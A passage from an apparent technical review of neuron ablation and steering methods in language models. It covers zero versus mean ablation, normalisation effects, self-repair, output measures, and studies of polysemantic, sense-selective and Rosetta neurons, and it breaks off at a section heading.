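Zero is not always a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is usually near 5, setting it to 0 is a large change, while mean ablation moves it only by its distance from 5. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used both methods to ablate the 1% of units most involved in a grammar task in several language models. In five models whose mean activations were close to zero, the performance losses from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the means often differ from zero, the correlation was 0.541. A ranking of GPT-2 neurons by sensitivity could therefore depend heavily on the type of ablation.

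Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation harms a model. It deletes information about the input, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that harmed the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this estimate, most of the importance a typical component seemed to have under zero ablation came from spoofing. The components were attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text) and whole MLP blocks, so the proportions may differ for single neurons.

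A scale proposed by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, shows how masking can spoof a signal. They studied pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on the other, with midpoint m, then replacing a with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 replaces the neuron's activation with the one from the other statement. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, masking it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes it past its value for the false statement. If the activations were 3 and 2.5, the dose would be −11. Masking can therefore be a mild or an extreme intervention, depending on the input.

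### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it and once more before the output. The usual method, LayerNorm, divides the vector by its standard deviation, so changing one neuron also rescales everything else in the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for the effect of the final rescaling on the logit of the correct next token (the score that the model converts into a probability):

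change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Here S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit. Suppose the logit is 20, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.40 − 0.51, or −0.11, so the 2% change in scale offsets nearly four-fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda studied attention heads, not neurons. They examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most to the correct prediction, and found that zero ablation reduced the divisor on all of them.

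Some neurons act almost entirely through this rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues examined "entropy neurons" in the final MLP block, which have large outgoing weights but write in directions that barely affect the logits. Their activity enlarges the divisor, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. When they held the divisor fixed, much of the effect of ablating entropy neurons disappeared, but the effect of ablating 100 randomly chosen neurons did not change significantly. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by retraining GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. In the retrained GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons had no effect.

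Baroni and colleagues also tested how well linear estimates predict real effects. Estimates of attention heads' direct contributions to the output were off by about 49% on average with LayerNorm and exact without it. But removing LayerNorm did not improve first-order estimates of effects that pass through all the later layers. Other nonlinearities must cause most of that error, so accounting for normalisation alone does not make the first-order rule reliable across a whole network.

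### Redundancy and compensation

If several neurons carry the same feature, masking one may have little effect because the others still supply it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features, avoids ablation for this reason and adds signal along a feature's direction instead. Added signal has an effect even when other neurons carry the feature, but it can push activations outside their normal range. Masking therefore tests whether the network can do without a neuron's signal, while amplification tests what an excess of that signal does.

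Later layers can also compensate when part of the network is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined this by ablating whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda found it for single attention heads across several families of language models. They compare the loss of a head's direct effect with the total change in the logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss, so an average can hide large differences between tokens.

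Ahmad and colleagues argue that this compensation is not a reaction to damage. In each of four language models, they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then varied the dose and measured the contribution of later units. Between doses of −1 and +1, a later unit's contribution E followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

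The "own" term is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 units already opposed the earlier neurons' signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off.

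If this account is right, a linear rule can still hold for moderate changes despite compensation, but its slope has to include the responses of later units as well as the neuron's own contribution. The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the units because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, while Rushing and Nanda estimate that it may account for 30%. The two studies ablated different components on different tasks, so the figures don't directly conflict.

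### Large changes

Changing a single neuron can produce a combination of activations that no natural input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with natural activation vectors that fill a circle of radius r. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. This departure from natural activations is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can be misleading if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave unused, because the experiment then measures behavior the network would not normally show.

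Amplification makes this more likely. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Multiplying a single neuron's activation by 15 changes it by d = 14a, which is 14 times the change from masking, even before any nonlinearity has an effect. Large scalings can also change what later layers detect. In an experiment from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, scaling up a hidden layer's response to a photograph of a cougar made an image classifier label the animal a cheetah. Scaling all of a layer's activations would not change the predicted class in a fully linear network. In a nonlinear one, it turns some later neurons on and others off, so the same direction can come to represent something else.

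### Measuring the change in the output

For language models, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p for the next token and the probabilities q after the change:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

This measure is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answer. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) averages it over all the tokens in a response. Both versions of the model receive the text that the original model wrote, so an early difference can't lead to two unrelated responses.

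Accuracy counts only whether the top prediction is correct, so it can disagree sharply with KL. Consider a model choosing between two tokens:

| Before | After | KL | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.226 | Same |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | Different |

The first change is much larger by KL divergence but has no effect on accuracy. The two measures also disagree about entropy neurons in real models, where ablating them alters the model's confidence but seldom changes its top prediction. So a neuron could rank as highly sensitive by one measure and insensitive by another.

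For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the logit shifts, weighted by the original probabilities. It therefore behaves more like the sum of squared shifts than the sum of absolute shifts, and doubling the shifts roughly quadruples it. Values are typically small. Ait Hou and Hwa report KL divergences of about 0.0001 to 0.001 after mean-ablating around 50 neurons at once. Another option is to measure the change in the model's prediction error, but ablation can improve some predictions and worsen others, so the changes may cancel in an average. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute change.

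Accuracy often doesn't change until many neurons are ablated, and removing any large group may do some harm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares the accuracy lost after masking a chosen group of MLP neurons with the accuracy lost after masking a random group of the same size. When the task was to complete a sentence with the correct name, masking the neurons that the paper's method had picked out as important left accuracy unchanged.

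An older approach asks how far a neuron must move before the network changes its answer. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, define a neuron's sensitivity on a given input as the smallest change to its activation that causes an image classifier to err. For a neuron in the last layer before the logits, the change needed to make a rival class overtake the correct one is

Δ = (correct logit − rival logit) / (weight to rival − weight to correct)

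If the correct class leads by 3, and the neuron's weights are 0.7 to the rival and 0.2 to the correct class, the neuron's activation must rise by 6 for the rival to draw level. A larger required change means a less sensitive neuron. This measure ignores how active the neuron normally is, which removes one confound but introduces another. Some neurons in the networks studied barely varied across the dataset, so natural inputs would be unlikely to produce the required change.

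Suri and Evans found that this measure was related to how easily an attacker could fool the network. In a standard classifier, small image changes designed to change the activation of just one sensitive neuron caused an error 34% of the time, and trying 16 neurons in turn raised this to 99.9%. Removing the most sensitive 20% of last-layer neurons lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, while removing nearly half of the layer, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. They did not count how many features each neuron represented, so the sensitive neurons could have been monosemantic or polysemantic.

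## The direct test in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small

In *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, Gong, Lai and Song (2025) counted the features on each neuron in two small language models and then changed the neurons' activations. They later revised the paper with James Evans as *Signal in the Noise* (ICLR 2026). They found that changing neurons with more features generally affected the output more, except that masking the neurons with the most features did little. The experiment doesn't separate a neuron's feature count from the size of its activations, so the count may not be the cause of the larger effect.

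Both models are tiny by current standards. Pythia-70M has six layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers, while GPT-2 Small has twelve layers and vectors of 768. Gong and colleagues chose them because SAEs were already available for the main parts of every layer.

### Assigning features to neurons

Each SAE has 32,768 features. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from passages that activate it, and Gong and colleagues merged features with similar descriptions into clusters. For each cluster, they found the three neurons most closely aligned with it and discarded any connection weaker than 0.2. A neuron's feature count is the number of clusters still connected to it. The similarity cutoff for merging features was 0.5 in the first version of the paper and 0.4 in the revision, and a lower cutoff tends to give lower counts because it merges more features.

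Limiting each cluster to three neurons can hide some polysemanticity. A feature direction of length 1 can have loadings above 0.2 on up to 24 neurons, because 24 squared loadings of just over 0.04 add up to less than 1. If a feature has a loading of 0.3 on three neurons and 0.25 on eight others, the feature counts only toward the first three neurons' totals. A neuron that makes a secondary contribution to many features could therefore have a count of zero. Gong and colleagues chose three because the SAEs had a sparsity setting of 3. However, the sparsity penalty in their training formula applies to feature activity, so it limits how many features are active at once, not how many neurons each feature uses.

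This study also uses "neuron" broadly, to mean one coordinate of the vectors that the SAEs take as input. These vectors come from the attention blocks, the MLP blocks and the residual stream, and have 512 or 768 coordinates, the same width as the model's embeddings. The experiment did not test the hidden units inside the MLP blocks, of which GPT-2 Small has 3,072 in each layer. No activation function acts on the tested coordinates one at a time, so the usual reason for treating neuron axes as special does not apply to them.

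### Measuring the shift in the output

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote three unfinished sentences for each token in the models' vocabularies, or 150,000 sentences per model. For "London", one was "The train from Paris was heading straight to". Gong and colleagues masked or amplified each neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 20. They then measured whether the model's predictions moved towards the meanings of the neuron's features.

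The main measure compares the model's ten most likely next tokens, O, with a set T of tokens that are close in meaning to the feature's most activating token:

c(O, T) = Σ pₜ × max cos(eₜ, eᵤ)

The sum runs over the tokens t in O, pₜ is the probability of token t, and the maximum is over the tokens u in T. The vectors eₜ and eᵤ are the model's embeddings of t and u. The shift is the value of c after the change minus its value before. The revised paper reports shifts relative to the starting value.

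Suppose T contains city names and the model has only two likely tokens. "Paris" has a probability of 0.2 and a similarity of 1 to the set, while "the" has a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2. Then c is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If amplifying a neuron changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, c rises to 0.46.

This measure is narrower than sensitivity in general. Changing a neuron could ruin the model's predictions without moving them towards any of the neuron's features, and c would barely reflect the damage. c can also rise without any change in meaning, because the ten probabilities don't have to add up to 1. If all ten increase by a fifth, so does c. KL divergence would measure the total change in the output, but not its direction.

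### What the neuron experiment found

By this count, fewer than 5% of the neurons in an average layer were polysemantic, or at most about 25 neurons in Pythia-70M and 38 in GPT-2 Small. Among the neurons with at least one strong connection, more than 33% had only one or two clusters. Others had dozens, and a few "super-neurons" had more than 500.

Neurons with higher counts generally produced larger shifts in the output, except for super-neurons. Masking super-neurons had less effect than masking neurons with lower counts, while amplifying them often had a far greater effect. Gong and colleagues suggest that super-neurons may be critical junctions in how the model organises meaning. The weak effect of masking is hard to reconcile with this, because masking a junction that the network relied on should change the output substantially.

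The first version of the paper shows these trends by plotting the average shift for each group of neurons with standard errors, and the revision uses box plots. Neither version includes a correlation or a significance test for the relationship between feature count and shift. Super-neurons are also a small part of a group that makes up less than 5% of each layer, so a few unusual neurons could account for their pattern.

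### Why masking and amplification differ

The experiment's design makes amplification look more powerful, because multiplying an activation by 20 changes it 19 times as much as masking does.

This doesn't fully explain why super-neurons ranked low for masking but high for amplification. The factor of 19 is the same for every neuron, so masking and amplification would rank the neurons in the same order if effects were proportional to the size of the change.

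Normalisation may explain the strong effect of amplification. Consider a residual stream of 512 numbers in which one neuron has activation a and the other 511 have a size of 1 and average out to zero. Changing that neuron rescales the others through LayerNorm:

| Neuron's activation | Effect of masking on the others | Effect of multiplying by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grow by 0.1% | Shrink by 25% |
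| 10 | Grow by 9% | Shrink by 88% |

Amplifying the neuron with the larger activation nearly erases everything else in the vector, regardless of how many features the neuron carries. If super-neurons have large activations, amplifying them would have a huge effect for this reason alone.

The weak effect of masking needs a different explanation, because in this example masking also matters more when the activation is large. Redundant neurons or later layers may compensate for a lost signal but not for a large excess. The measure may instead miss some of the change in the output. If masking a neuron with 500 clusters moves the predictions in many unrelated directions, the shift towards any one cluster could be small even though the total change is large.

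### Could the counts arise by chance?

An SAE with 32,768 features has many chances to produce a large loading by accident. A formula in Delisle and Tan (2026), *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, can be used to estimate how often this would happen. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and a fixed one follows a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution. A feature's loading on a neuron is its cosine with the neuron's axis, which is a fixed direction. The figures below are calculated from the formula and are not published results.

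| Model | Chance that a random feature's loading exceeds 0.2 in size | Expected number per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 5 in a million | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 in 100 million | 0.0007 |

With random features, about 15% of the neurons in a Pythia-70M layer would have at least one loading above the threshold, and about 1% would have two or more. Counts of one or two in Pythia-70M are therefore weak evidence that the model has assigned features to a particular neuron. In GPT-2 Small, even one such loading is unlikely to be due to chance. A count of 500 is about 3,000 times the count expected by chance in Pythia-70M and far above it in GPT-2 Small. Merging features and limiting each cluster to three neurons would make high counts by chance even rarer.

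The number of features alone therefore does not explain super-neurons. However, the calculation assumes the features are independent, and learned features may share a common component. If hundreds of them point partly in the same direction, and that direction is close to one neuron's axis, they will all count towards that neuron.

### Neurons with very large activations

Language models contain directions that could have this effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that very few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in two coordinates and only at certain tokens, such as the first one in the text. Their values stay much the same whatever the input.

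Delisle and Tan measured the influence of massive activations in both models that Gong and colleagues used. In the middle of the network, a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations and 82% in Pythia-70M's. An SAE has to rebuild this direction from its features, and SAEs that only limit the number of active features tended to use dozens of features that each pointed partly along it.

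The SAEs in the neuron experiment have a penalty on how strongly features activate, which may increase the number of features partly aligned with the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan added a similar penalty to GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 features, that number rose from about 65 to about 1,300. They counted features with cosines between roughly 0.1 and 0.55 to the dominant direction, and about 17 of 3,072 random directions would qualify. Suppose the dominant direction has a component of 0.8 on one neuron. A feature with a cosine of 0.3 to that direction would then get a loading of about 0.24 on the neuron from this overlap alone, which is above the threshold. Hundreds of features with unrelated meanings could be assigned to the neuron in this way because its activations are large.

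Large activations would also make a neuron appear more sensitive, because scaling changes them by more. If neurons with more features tend to have larger activations, scaling those neurons would have larger effects in this experiment, even if all neurons are equally sensitive to a change of the same size.

In larger models, a few coordinates with large activations can matter a lot. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied last-layer coordinates that have extreme values on most inputs. Setting 36 of Pythia-12B's 5,120 coordinates to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model tested. The outlier coordinates mostly help to predict common words such as "the", so their importance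 doesn't seem to come from encoding many unrelated features.

A large activation doesn't always have a large effect, though. In OPT-13B, zeroing the four outlier coordinates lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Macocco and colleagues found that these coordinates' contributions to the words they might be expected to favour summed to almost zero.

The weak effect of masking super-neurons is evidence against identifying them with massive activations. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting massive activations to zero severely degrades a model, while replacing them with their average does little harm. Delisle and Tan found that using a single average can sometimes do harm too. Fixing GPT-2's component along the dominant direction at its overall average raised prediction error from 3.93 to 4.73, while using the average for each position in the text left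 the error almost unchanged. If super-neurons held massive activations, masking them should therefore do serious damage. Gong and colleagues' measure could have missed such damage, but that is speculation.

If massive activations create super-neurons, super-neurons should be concentrated in the layers where the dominant direction accounts for most of the variance, and should sit at the coordinates with the largest activations. In Pythia-160M, a larger relative of Pythia-70M, this direction accounted for 10% of the variance after the first layer and 93% after the fourth. A fairer test of sensitivity would also change every neuron by the same fixed amount instead of scaling its activation.

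### Steering along overlapping features

Gong and colleagues devoted most of the study to interference between features, not to single neurons. They chose several hundred target features in each model and looked for other features with unrelated descriptions whose directions overlapped with the targets. They then pushed the activation vector along an overlapping feature's direction and measured whether the output moved towards the target.

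Greater overlap generally produced a larger shift. In one example, the target was place names, and Pythia-70M was completing the sentence "In the next week, we will go to". Pushing along a feature for particular surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and "London" by 1.2.

This result is expected from the geometry of overlapping directions. The experiment adds evidence that the effect persists through the later layers and changes the model's predictions, but like other evidence about directions, it provides little information about neurons with many features.

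The reported shifts are also best cases, so they show how far an overlapping feature can shift the output, not how far it typically does. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried a range of strengths in both directions and kept the one that moved the output furthest towards the target. They excluded cases where the output moved more towards the feature they had pushed than towards the target.

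The effect was initially about a hundred times weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M. The gap narrowed to about ten times when the researchers removed target features that barely responded even to a push along their own direction. They also ran a smaller version of the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. By a second measure, the total probability of the target tokens among the top ten, the most strongly overlapping features had comparable effects in all three models.

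Strong overlap between unrelated features was uncommon. Few features overlapped with another by more than 0.4, and most pairs that did had similar meanings. Some pairs that seemed unrelated had a hidden connection. For example, one feature responded to playing cards and its partner to people who wrote economic studies, one of whom is named Card. When two language models reviewed the overlapping pairs that Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small shared, one judged 9.5% to be related and the other 26.8%. They agreed on about 81% of the pairs, and both considered more than 70% unrelated.

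### Transfer to larger models

Gong and colleagues also tested whether overlaps in the two small models could predict the behaviour of larger ones. They added words to a prompt that activate a feature overlapping with the target, and recorded how often a word of the target type entered the model's top ten predictions. The first version of the paper gives these results for place names:

| Model | Words for overlapping features | Random words | Place names themselves |
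|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 31.1% | 22.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 19.1% | 13.5% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.6% | 20.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 26.7% | 15.5% | 39.2% |

The effect was about as strong in the larger models as in the small ones, which suggests that the models share some overlaps. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that polysemanticity isn't purely random. If the overlaps came from chance at the start of training, separately trained models would be unlikely to share them. But the models were trained on similar kinds of text, so some shared overlaps may reflect real associations between words that aren't captured in the feature descriptions.

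The revised paper covers eight types of word, counts appearances in the top 30 predictions, and adds Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Transfer was strong for places, science and numbers but inconsistent for people, animals, emotions, colours and times. Testing those last five types in the three larger models gives 15 comparisons with random words. Words for overlapping features did significantly better in seven of them, by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points. That is more than expected by chance, but the gains are small. Colours showed no significant effect in any of the five models.

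Some of these failures also occurred in the small models, where the researchers had measured the overlaps directly, so a failure to transfer can't explain those cases. In Pythia-70M, random words did better than words for overlapping features when the target was people, animals or colours. Either the overlap between two features is a poor guide to the effect of a word in a prompt, or the word lists were too noisy. One result for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct suggests noise, since adding actual animal words put an animal in the top 30 predictions 26% of the time, compared with 38% for random words.

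Gong and colleagues separately tested the effect of steering on general performance. They applied 174 steering directions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a quarter of their original strength and measured accuracy on 500 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Accuracy started at 77.2% and fell by an average of about 2.8 points, with decreases for 149 directions and increases for the other 25. They did not compare these results with random directions of the same strength, so the damage may have little to do with overlap between features.

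### Limits and replication

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features are unstable, which makes the neuron counts uncertain. They also note that they steered only one feature in one layer at a time, and that combinations across layers could have stronger effects. They measured only the next token, mainly in two small models, and did not test how changes to neurons affect longer tasks.

The transfer results don't extend the neuron finding to larger models. Gong and colleagues masked and amplified single neurons only in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, while the tests on Llama and the larger Gemma model used prompts and steering directions. As of December 2026, no replication of the neuron experiment appears to have been published, in the same models or in larger ones. A lack of SAEs is no longer an obstacle, since Delisle and Tan analysed publicly released ones for models in the Gemma,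 Llama and Qwen families.

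## Which neurons do the most damage when removed or pruned

Gong and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only one that compares each neuron's feature count with the effect of changing that neuron. Many other researchers have removed neurons and measured the damage, but they chose the neurons by some other property, such as how strongly each one prefers a single class of image or whether it recurs in other models. Some of these properties are related to monosemanticity, though, and in language models, removing more selective neurons has tended to do more damage, which is the opposite of what one would expect if removing polysemantic neurons did the most damage.

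### Selective neurons in image classifiers

The question first became a dispute about image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend most on neurons that respond to one class. They defined a neuron's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ₂ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The score is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

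Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time. In these networks, replacing activations with their averages did more harm than zeroing them, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2 Small. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons may harm a network.

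But class selectivity is a poor guide to how many features a neuron detects. A neuron that detects only grass is monosemantic, but its selectivity is close to 0 if grass appears about equally often in images of every class. A neuron that detects both pillows and lamps is polysemantic but could be highly selective for bedrooms. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can also be high for neurons with information about several classes, and it predicted damage no better. They noted that they had not measured selectivity for features.

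Removing a neuron can also greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single neurons from AlexNet, an early deep image classifier that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

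This explains much of the disagreement. In AlexNet, removing a more selective neuron did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class it affected most. The total size of a neuron's weights predicted both kinds of damage, so a neuron's strength matters as well as what it encodes.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues also rotated a layer's activations at random, set one coordinate of the rotated vector to zero, and rotated the result back. Each rotated coordinate mixes whatever the original neurons encode. Removing one harmed the worst-affected class less than removing a real neuron did, while the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. Mixing had a similar effect in the two-feature example discussed earlier, where it spread the damage more evenly without changing its average size.

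### Redundant neurons

Removing one neuron at a time can hide its importance if other neurons carry the same feature. Leavitt and Morcos raised this objection to the earlier studies, including Morcos's own, in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020). They pointed to work by Amjad and colleagues, who also found that selective neurons were unimportant when removed one at a time. But when Amjad and colleagues removed many neurons cumulatively, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020).

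*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found features that several neurons represented at once, and this redundancy made the network more robust to damage. Some neurons mattered for most classes, others for only a few, and some for none. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons from AlexNet one at a time, always picking the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten by more than 40%. Removing the same number at random had almost no effect.

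Redundancy could bias a comparison between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Single-neuron ablation will make polysemantic neurons look more sensitive than they are if features with their own neuron have backups more often than features that share neurons, and less sensitive if the reverse is true. Leavitt and Morcos also objected that ablation tests only a network that learned to rely on the missing neuron, so they changed selectivity during training instead.

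Early results from language models were also hard to reconcile. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones, and another in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had no clear effect.

### Neurons that separate the senses of a word

Ait Hou and Hwa tested a narrower kind of selectivity, the ability to distinguish two meanings of one word. They first asked why a neuron in a language model's MLP blocks might respond to two unrelated meanings. For 407 ambiguous words, they measured how similar the activations were in four kinds of sentence pair:

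| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money), "bank" (money) | "bank" (money), "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money), "lender" | "bank" (money), an unrelated word |

In all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

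To compare the two influences, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the second of these similarities from the first, then divided by the difference in similarity between the same word used in the same sense and unrelated words. If a shared word adds w to the similarity and a shared meaning adds m, this ratio is (w − m)/(w + m). In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which implies that the word's share of the combined contribution fell from about 87% to about 65%.

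They argue that repeated words therefore confound measures of superposition, because a neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses may just be detecting the word. SAEs don't remove the problem, since between 18% and 36% of their features active on ambiguous words failed to separate the two senses. An SAE four times as large gave similar results.

A feature that fails to separate two senses of a word doesn't necessarily encode that word, though. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example responds similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of inputs. A feature active that often can't be specific to any one word, and it may track something else.

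In the ablation experiments, a neuron counted as sense-selective if its average activations on the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations. It counted as sense-blind if they differed by less than half a standard deviation and its activation was above the median. Fewer than 1% of neurons in GPT-2 were sense-selective. Some of these could be chance findings, because the dataset had about ten sentences per sense and sometimes only five. In a simple calculation that assumes normally distributed activations, about 1.3% of neurons would differ this much by chance with five sentences per sense, and about 0.03% with ten.

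Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of sense-selective, sense-blind or random neurons with their averages at the position of the ambiguous word, using equal numbers of neurons from each layer. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons produced three to five times the KL divergence of ablating sense-blind or random ones. In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio fell to between 1.2 and 2.1. They did not run the experiment on the 70-billion-parameter model.

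They also tested whether the damage fell on the intended meaning. The measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well: a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. These are the changes in GPT-2, averaged over 53 words:

| Neurons ablated | First sense | Second sense |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first sense | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second sense | +0.10 | +2.62 |
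| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, where specificity is the gap between the changes for the two senses. That figure is an average over both senses, but the gap was 2.52 for the second sense and only 0.66 for the first, which is less than three times the gap of 0.24 for sense-blind neurons. Removing random neurons also changed perplexity on the first sense more than removing the neurons selective for it did, so the evidence for that sense is weak.

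The distinction between sense-selective and sense-blind neurons gave a small benefit in model editing. ROME changes a fact in a language model by rewriting weights in an MLP block. Ait Hou and Hwa used it to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word and measured how well the prediction for the other sense was preserved. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, while editing only sense-blind neurons lowered it to 0.512. The improvement was statistically significant, but most of the side effects remained.

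These results don't show that monosemantic neurons are more sensitive. A neuron that distinguishes the money and river senses of a word may also respond to French text and musical keys, while one that doesn't distinguish senses may encode only a single word. The groups also had equal numbers of neurons but weren't matched on how much ablation changed each neuron's activation, so the selective neurons may have undergone larger changes.

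### Neurons that recur across models

Rosetta neurons, which have similar activation patterns in separately trained models, come closer to a test of monosemanticity. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) finds them by running the same 10 million tokens of text through two language models and correlating the activations of every MLP neuron in one with those of every MLP neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart.

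The reason to expect such neurons to be monosemantic is that two networks will probably mix features in different ways. Let s be the strength of a neuron's main feature divided by the strength of everything else on the neuron, with strength measured as variance. If two neurons share a main feature but nothing else, their correlation is

1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′))

where s′ is the same ratio in the second model. If both ratios are 4, the correlation is 0.8. If both are 0.25, it is only 0.2, and the match is easy to miss.

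Dravid and colleagues also assume that a network can keep only a limited number of features cleanly separated and prioritizes those that most improve its predictions. This resembles the capacity budget of Scherlis and colleagues. The assumption implies that the most important features tend to have neurons largely to themselves, while less important ones share neurons. Removing a nearly monosemantic neuron should then do more damage than removing a heavily shared one.

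Matching Pythia-160M with GPT-2 identified 2,672 Rosetta neurons among Pythia's 36,864 MLP neurons, or about 7%. Setting them all to zero sharply worsened Pythia's predictions. Zeroing an equal number of other neurons from each layer did much less harm in all five random samples, so the difference can't be due to Rosetta neurons being in more important layers.

The damage from removing Rosetta neurons could still be due to activation size, since the control groups did not match them in average activation or outgoing weights. Evidence that Rosetta neurons are monosemantic is also indirect. Dravid and colleagues measured whether a neuron's outgoing weights favoured a small set of tokens. Rosetta neurons scored higher than the rest, but the gap grew with model size, and Pythia-160M is near the small end of the range. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so some matched neurons may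 be only loosely alike. A polysemantic neuron could also recur across separately trained models if those models share some overlaps between unrelated features, as Gong and colleagues' transfer results suggest.

### Wasserstein neurons

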